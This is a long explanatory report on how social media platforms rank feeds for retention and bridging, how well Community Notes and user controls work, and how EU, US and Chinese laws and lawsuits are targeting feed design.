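### Ranking for return visits

According to Cunningham (2023), *Ranking by Engagement*, platforms rank by engagement mainly to increase retention, the companies' term for people continuing to come back. But a return visit may come days later and have many causes, so engineers look for earlier signs that people will return.

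In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return for more like it. They used more than 63,000 answers from 18 countries to train a model that predicts the probability of a positive answer. The ranking software adds a fixed bonus to a video's score if this probability is above 76%. If it is below 38%, the software subtracts a penalty that grows as the probability falls.

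In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (95% interval 0.004% to 0.056%). Taps on "Not interested" fell by 2.6%, and reported content fell by 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish whether people benefit in the long run.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) found that Pinterest users who saved images or explored a subject in depth were more likely to become regular users, while those who skimmed many subjects were less likely to. Adding a reward for deeper sessions raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports a gain of the same size from ranking images by whether people would return to them after saving them.

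Wang and colleagues also tried treating it as a sign of dislike when someone opened an image and left within a second. The first test improved the overall averages, but longer measurement showed a drop in Pinterest use among less active users. The engineers cut the threshold for those users to half a second, and the decline disappeared.

They justify these signals partly by noting that people return sooner after longer sessions. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and keen users probably both stay longer and return sooner. A company that uses session length as a stand-in for retention is also nearly back to ranking by time spent.

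Even a perfect measure of retention would not show what people want on reflection. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a visit could lose more than half its value without anyone staying away. Real people may also return out of habit, or because their friends are there, like the students who would have paid to have TikTok disappear from campus. Meta's survey has the same problem because respondents predict their own behavior, so someone who has failed three times to quit an app could truthfully answer "very likely".

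Creators could game a retention score by splitting a story into parts and ending each on a cliffhanger. Users would then have to make extra visits just to find out what happened.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

Bridging-based ranking favors content approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm then decides which notes everyone sees. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give its formula:

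predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The rater intercept measures how generous a person's ratings are. The factors place raters and notes on a single scale of viewpoints. The software works out this scale from patterns in the ratings, without data on anyone's party. The note intercept measures the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint don't explain. In the 2022 version, a note appears if its intercept is at least 0.40.

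In this invented example, the overall mean is 0.2 and every rater has an intercept of 0. Left-wing raters have a factor of −1 and right-wing raters have a factor of 1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 76 of 80 (95%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 1 of 20 (5%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All raters who found it helpful | 77 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
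| Note factor | −0.45 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Shown to everyone? | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.95 for left-wing raters and 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.05 for right-wing ones, which matches their ratings. Note B ranks higher even though note A has more votes, because much of note A's support comes from raters' viewpoints.

If only the left-wing raters had seen note A, the software couldn't distinguish a good note from a partisan one. The note's intercept (helpfulness) and factor (viewpoint) would have to add up to 0.75, the gap between 0.95 and 0.2, and any split would fit. The software penalizes large values, intercepts five times as heavily as factors, and picks the split with the smallest total penalty. That split assigns 0.625 to viewpoint and only 0.125 to helpfulness, so the note would stay hidden. Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required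 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have displayed it.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed about 16,000 users to test notes that scored well under the formula. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

### What the notes achieve

Estimates differ on how much Community Notes reduce sharing. Twitter's experiment found that showing a note reduced reposts by up to 34%, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025). *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis that found an average reduction of 61% and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement.

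Timing may explain part of the disagreement. If a note halves sharing once it appears, but 80% of the reposts a post would otherwise get have already happened, the note prevents only 10% of the total. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) conclude from earlier research that notes moderately reduce the spread of misinformation and lead some authors to delete their posts, but may arrive too late to be decisive.

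Notes often appear late. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis of a year of X's data for the research group ISD, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict. In November 2025, after criticism of the delays, X began testing a new way of scoring notes.

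Most notes never appear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, using data up to June 2026, found that 9.4% had a "helpful" rating, and that this share had been falling since May 2024. The rate varies by language, and *Community Notes* (2025) reports a rate of 5.8% for Polish. Notes confirming that a post is accurate can't appear, according to *Fact-check?* (2026).

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that of the 43,782 notes X displayed, 30.2% later disappeared. Once a note became visible, it received many more ratings, and those from people who usually disagreed with its author became more negative. Notes on politics, health and posts by influential users were especially likely to disappear.

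Coverage of false claims is also low. De la Fuente and colleagues sampled popular falsehoods about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found notes on only 13 of the posts with false claims that it reviewed before the 2026 US midterms, leaving 93.1% without one. Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar program. Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Meta has not published its algorithm or ratings, so researchers can't examine its program as closely as X's.

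These gaps follow partly from the design, because a correction that one party doesn't want to hear tends not to win agreement. De la Fuente and colleagues estimate that about half of displayed notes concern lighter subjects such as culture and lifestyle, and suspect that people of all parties trust the program partly because so many of its notes don't involve political disputes.

AI has made notes quicker to write. According to a headline listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots now write half of X's notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six that dominate. People still rate the notes, and *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) treats the raters' limited time as the main constraint.

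Volunteers do much of the work that a platform might otherwise pay for. People who write misleading posts seem to lose few followers. Opponents of a note can try to vote it down after it appears. A coordinated group might also build a record of rating notes the way the other side does, then use that record to make a partisan note look bipartisan.

There is less evidence on using bridging to rank the feed itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook study in which comments that appealed to a politically diverse audience tended to be more respectful and helpful. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking closest to bridging had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. Under such a system, creators could probably do well by posting uncontroversial content, such as puppies, and people with a justified but unpopular complaint might lose their audience.

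### Buttons and settings

Platforms also let people adjust their own feeds, but few do. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users use any ranking control besides following accounts. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% opted out of the ranked feed. Changing the default has a much larger effect than offering an option. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A legal duty to offer an alternative feed may therefore change little if people have to find the setting and turn it on themselves.

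The buttons themselves can be weak. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers for *Does This Button Work?* (2022). It compared people whose clicks reached YouTube with people whose clicks did nothing:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

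YouTube replied that it doesn't block whole topics because that could create echo chambers. But someone who presses "Not interested" and keeps getting similar videos has little reason to press it again.

TikTok and Instagram let users reset their recommendations, and TikTok also lets them choose to see more or less of broad topics. A reset erases what the system has learned about a user, but the system then learns in the same way as before, so someone who still stops to watch every street fight will soon have a feed full of them again.

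The clicks of a small minority can still improve everyone's feed. Facebook used taps on the "X" in the corner of a post to train a model that predicts dislike. Adding the model to the ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10% and raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3%. Using these clicks in ranking also gives people a reason to abuse the buttons, for example by organizing a group to report or hide a rival's posts. Some platforms limit how much such signals count or give less weight to users who misuse them.

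Controls require time and attention from users. Heavy users who have trouble stopping may be the least likely to look for a setting.

### Feeds built by outsiders

Bluesky lets people outside the company build custom feeds. When a user opens one, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the feed maker's server, then fetches and displays them. A feed might show only astronomy photographs, or posts from friends who rarely write. Users can therefore get a different ranking without persuading one company to change its formula for everyone.

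William Brady's experiment suggests that people may enjoy a calmer feed. But the researchers assigned the feeds, so the result doesn't show how many people would choose a calmer one, and partisans might prefer an angrier one.

The people who run custom feeds pay for the servers and often earn nothing from the feeds. Creators can easily game a feed that selects posts by keyword by including the keyword. But they can't tailor their posts to one dominant formula if their audience uses hundreds of different feeds. Custom feeds would be harder to offer on Facebook, where outside developers would need access to posts that people have shared only with friends.

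### Slowing down shares and autoplay

Companies can also make actions such as forwarding less convenient without changing the ranking. In April 2020 WhatsApp, a messaging service without a ranked feed, stopped people from forwarding already widely forwarded messages to more than one chat at a time. It reported that the number of such messages fell by 70%. The limit applies to useful health warnings as well as false rumors, so it also hinders people with urgent and accurate news. A determined user can get around it by copying the text into a new message.

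Before the 2020 US election, Twitter began inviting people who tapped "Retweet" to add a comment first. Retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, and sharing fell by 20% overall. Twitter had hoped that people would share more thoughtfully, but 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word of agreement. It dropped the prompt that December. These are the company's own figures from an unusual period, so they are weak evidence about what the prompt would do in an ordinary month.

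When Meta's researchers removed all reshares for some users that fall, they also removed a good deal of reliable news. Most platforms also have a reason to resist such limits. X's August 2026 formula, for example, gave its largest positive weight to the chance that someone would copy a post's link to share it.

Turning off autoplay makes people decide whether to keep watching. In a 2025 experiment with 76 Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that those who disabled it watched less. The result may not carry over to TikTok, where people already swipe to reach the next video. Where turning off autoplay does reduce viewing, the platform has less time to show ads, and creators could respond by making longer videos to postpone the decision.

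## Laws, enforcement and lawsuits aimed at feeds

Platforms made most of these changes voluntarily and could drop them, as Twitter dropped its retweet prompt. China, the European Union and several American states now have laws about feeds, and in 2026 American courts began to hold companies liable for the design of their apps. In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | What it would change | Whom it covers | Status |
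|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Adds a feed without profiling; makes large platforms assess and reduce risks | Users in the EU | In force |
| European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta | Turns off infinite scroll and autoplay; makes recommendations less repetitive | Users in the EU | Preliminary findings |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Lets people switch off autoplay, streaks and some notifications | Consumers in the EU | Draft, not formally proposed as of November 11 |
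| California's SB 976 | Turns off feeds built from past behavior unless a parent consents | Under-18s | A judge refused in August to block key parts |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Does the same, and stops overnight notifications about such feeds | Under-18s | Passed in 2024; takes effect 180 days after final rules |
| Meta's settlement with US states | Limits daily use, blocks the apps at night and mutes notifications in school hours | Teenagers | In effect since August 27 |
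| New Mexico court order | Caps monthly use, hides like counts and mutes notifications | Under-18s in New Mexico | Meta has said it will appeal |
| China's recommendation rules | Let people turn off personalized recommendations | Users in mainland China | In force since March 2022 |

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

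The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means analyzing a person's data to predict things such as their interests. This version doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so the ranking still depends on other people's engagement.

Companies can leave the personalized feed as the default, and few people change defaults. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over how hard it was to find and keep the non-personalized feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that feed easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop the apps from switching people back to the personalized one.

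### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings against TikTok over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender. Preliminary findings are formal charges that a company can answer before a final decision. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok rejected the Commission's description of its app and said it would challenge the findings.

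In July the Commission brought similar charges over Facebook and Instagram, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive* (2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and it found the apps' existing time controls easy to dismiss or hard to use. Meta replied that the findings overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day, but this doesn't answer the charges as they apply to adults. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, as reported in Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

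On November 6 the Commission found that TikTok had failed to properly assess or reduce the risk of its ranking system creating "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They also said that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". This is a mistake because people may engage with videos they don't want more of. TikTok disputes the findings.

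In the argument over YouTube, a rabbit hole meant a path to more and more extreme videos. The Commission's complaint against TikTok is about repetition, which is much easier to show because a recommender that learns from engagement will normally offer more of whatever someone watches. It is harder to show that the repetition does damage, but the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made any particular person ill, because the charge is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk.

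TikTok could reduce repetition by lowering the scores of videos on the same topic, as X does for posts by the same author. X cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5% and the third to 43.75%. Suppose three weight-loss videos score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and a cooking video scores 0.50. If TikTok applied X's discounts to topics, the second and third weight-loss videos would fall to 0.55 and 0.38, and the cooking video would move from last to third place. The software would have to recognize topics reliably, though, and a teenager looking for videos about recovering from an eating disorder might find fewer of them.

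### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission is also preparing a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, that would cover addictive design more directly. It had not formally proposed the act as of November 11, according to 张 (2026) in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, which summarizes press reports of a draft. The draft would require companies to let adults switch off autoplay, daily-streak rewards and notifications unrelated to their own activity. It also covers chatbots that simulate a relationship to keep people talking. The maximum fine would again be 6% of annual revenue.

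The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the law would bring benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved, and continuing costs to businesses of €678 million. But the law also covers manipulative interfaces and digital contracts, so these figures are a poor guide to the effects of regulating feeds alone. The benefits also depend on how many people would use the switches. Changing the default, as the Commission has asked Meta to do, would probably achieve more.

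Once the Commission proposes the law, the European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text, which often takes more than a year.

### Whose speech is a recommendation?

American attempts to regulate feeds face two legal obstacles. The First Amendment limits how far governments can restrict speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what other people post.

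In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts and left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to how users behave. That open question might cover a feed ordered purely by predicted engagement.

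Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform. *Anderson v. TikTok* concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own expression, its recommendations are not just information from someone else, and Section 230 doesn't protect them. It therefore revived much of her mother's lawsuit. In 2025 another federal appeals court took the opposite view of Facebook's algorithm in *M.P. v. Meta*, holding that Section 230 applies because arranging other people's posts is part of what a publisher does.

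Critics accuse the companies of inconsistency for calling a feed their own speech when they challenge a law and other people's speech when someone sues them. The two positions can be consistent, because a newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, and Section 230 protects websites that make similar choices. The companies' position is weakest on whether software that predicts clicks makes expressive choices of this kind.

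### Feeds for minors in California and New York

California's SB 976 relies on that distinction. It bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning personalized streams built from their past behavior, unless a parent consents. According to *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026), the disputed provisions also limit a minor's default feed to one hour a day, and platforms must start assessing users' ages by 2027.

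Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these provisions. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused, finding that the companies were unlikely to win on First Amendment grounds. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, since banning posts about self-harm involves a value judgment. But he reasoned that a platform that recommends cat videos because it expects the user to watch them isn't expressing the view that cats are good. He called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

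Davila's comparison fits the prediction models better than the finished ranking. An estimate that someone has a 4% chance of liking a video is not a judgment of the video's quality. But people choose the weights, and when Facebook's staff cut the value of an angry reaction to zero and YouTube's staff lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, they were judging what deserved an audience. A company could therefore strengthen its First Amendment argument by building more judgments about quality into its formula, but under the reasoning in *Anderson*, it might lose the protection of Section 230 by doing so.

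New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in June 2024. Unless a parent consents, it bans feeds built from a minor's data and notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The ban begins 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025.

Under both laws, teenagers can still follow accounts and see their posts. In Meta's 2020 experiments, adults given chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, which is the aim of laws against compulsive use, but they also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. These results give some idea of how the laws might affect teenagers, though nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

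Some governments have tried to keep young people off social media instead of changing what they see there. Such bans don't change the ranking for everyone old enough to join. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Britain's government plans a similar ban, which was still before Parliament in November, according to 张. France's parliament voted in July 2026 to ban under-15s, but the Constitutional Council blocked the law over free expression, privacy and age checks.

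### The Los Angeles verdict

Thousands of people have sued platforms, mostly over the design of the apps and the companies' failure to warn users, because Section 230 generally shields platforms from lawsuits over particular users' posts. A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, brought the first of these cases to reach a jury verdict. She had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood and, according to testimony, had at times spent up to 16 hours a day on social media.

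On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is 70% of the total, or $4.2 million. According to Scientific American, the design features at issue included infinite scroll and autoplay. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google said it planned to appeal.

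The plaintiff's lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. In one message quoted by Common Dreams, an Instagram employee wrote, "We're basically pushers", and added that people were using the app so much they could no longer feel the reward. A 2015 review found four million children under 13 on Instagram, although the company doesn't allow them to join. The message shows that an employee was worried, and possibly joking, but it doesn't show that the app affects the brain in this way. The review is stronger evidence because it shows that the company knew young children were using the app.

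The verdict doesn't require either company to change anything. It matters mainly as a test case for other plaintiffs. *Meta and YouTube found liable for addictive platforms and mental health harms*, from the Partnership to End Addiction, puts their number at more than 1,600. If each won $6 million, which is very unlikely, the total would be more than $9.6 billion.

### Meta's settlement with the states

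The states' case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features to hook children and hiding the dangers, and 29 states accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta settled in the second week, agreeing to pay about $18 billion over ten years, though PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* gives a lower figure.

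By default, the apps will limit teenagers to two hours a day, and teenagers can't turn the limit off themselves. The apps will also block them at night and mute notifications during school hours. The agreement took effect on August 27, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, and its deadlines run from that date. It resolves the claims of 48 states, but not Florida's or New Mexico's. Florida's attorney general called the money "peanuts". Spread over ten years, it equals about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

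The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the settlement leaves Meta's business model in place. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and holding young people's attention is part of that business. Under a two-hour limit, Meta still has every reason to make those two hours as absorbing as possible, but the limit removes some of the reward for doing so. A ranking change that would have kept a teenager scrolling for a third hour no longer gains Meta anything.

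Meta (2026) has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. Meta still faces thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts after the settlement (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

### The New Mexico order

New Mexico sued Meta separately and won twice. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its apps. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a penalty of $375 million. On August 6, after a second trial, this one without a jury, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. Public nuisance law is more often applied to pollution, and the judge repeatedly compared Meta to a factory. He ordered the company to put $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and education.

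In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications made the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many adolescents, and that recommendations could create rabbit holes. But he refused to order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or the ranking algorithm.

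He reasoned that changing those features might violate the First Amendment or Section 230, because they determine how people see other people's posts. Meta's competitors also use them, and a rule for Meta alone could badly damage its business. He found the state's proposals for the algorithm too vague to enforce, and compared them to taking over a factory to reduce its pollution. He concluded that rules for the whole industry should come from legislators or the executive branch.

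The order does require Meta to make these changes for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- It must stop most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- It must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- It must limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month.
- It must show warnings and advice, including an explanation of rabbit holes and how to reset recommendations.

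The cap works out to three hours a day, so it would affect only fairly heavy users. Hiding like counts by default should reach many more people than an optional setting would, but it may do little to reduce compulsive use, since the most frequent posters seem to respond least to likes.

Biedscheid granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms, but the order does bar Meta from ever recommending a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it. Evidence for this rule came from an internal 2019 document, which reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, belonged to teenagers. The rule is easy to check, whereas a court would struggle to decide whether a feed had become less addictive.

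The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta said it would appeal, and Source NM reports that the state's attorney general planned to ask for the money during the appeal. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that a separate $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico comes from a case about user data, not the design of feeds.

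### China's recommendation rules

China regulated recommendation algorithms before the EU or any American state. Its rules, which took effect on March 1, 2022, apply to feeds, search results, online shopping and delivery apps. Companies must let people turn off personalized recommendations and choose or delete the interest labels attached to their accounts. They may not use models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and they may not recommend to minors any content that could cause internet addiction.

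On paper, the off switch goes further than the EU's profiling-free feed, because it applies to companies of every size. But the same rules also give the state more control over ranking. They require companies to promote "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics, and companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. Fines under these rules are at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, though regulators can also order a company to suspend updates.

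The public register describes each algorithm only briefly. Outsiders can check whether an app has an off switch, but not whether its ranking has become less likely to encourage compulsive use.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of these measures argue that the evidence of harm is too weak to justify them. According to findings cited in Scientific American, young people who use social media in moderation have higher wellbeing than those who don't use it. Most research on adolescents is correlational, and adults who quit Facebook felt only slightly better.

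The trials did not settle that dispute and are weak evidence about how much feeds harm teenagers in general, because the courts were answering different questions. The Los Angeles jury had to decide what happened to one woman. A study that finds a small average effect doesn't show that the jury was wrong, since a few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. In New Mexico, the state had to show that Meta contributed substantially to the problem. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that Meta could be liable even though other companies and causes also contributed.

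Another objection is that restricting one app sends people to another. The deactivation experiments support this, and Meta has made the same point about teenagers. It is a good argument against orders that bind only one company, and Biedscheid accepted a version of it. It is weaker against laws like SB 976, which also apply to competing platforms, although teenagers could still switch to video games.

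Critics object on free-speech grounds that governments shouldn't decide how people receive lawful speech, and that enforcing rules for minors may require adults to prove their age. Supporters reply that the California and New York laws don't remove any posts or single out any opinion, and that a teenager can still search for a video or follow its creator. The EU's rabbit-hole case is more vulnerable to the free-speech objection because it depends on what the videos are about. An American rule against repeatedly recommending sad videos would probably face a much stricter test in court than a rule against using a child's viewing history.

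### Why few cases concern polarization

Nearly all of this enforcement concerns compulsive use and minors. Lawyers can present one child's medical history and screen time to a jury, whereas plaintiffs suing over polarization would have to show how a feed harmed a whole society. The First Amendment would also make it very hard for an American government to penalize a platform for promoting hostile political posts.

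The DSA goes further by requiring large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate. In December 2024, after Romania's top court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled election risks, including manipulation of its recommender. In January 2026 it extended an existing investigation of X to cover the platform's switch to Grok-based ranking. But in both cases the Commission is examining whether the company assessed and reduced risks, which would not require measuring whether its feed had made anyone more polarized.
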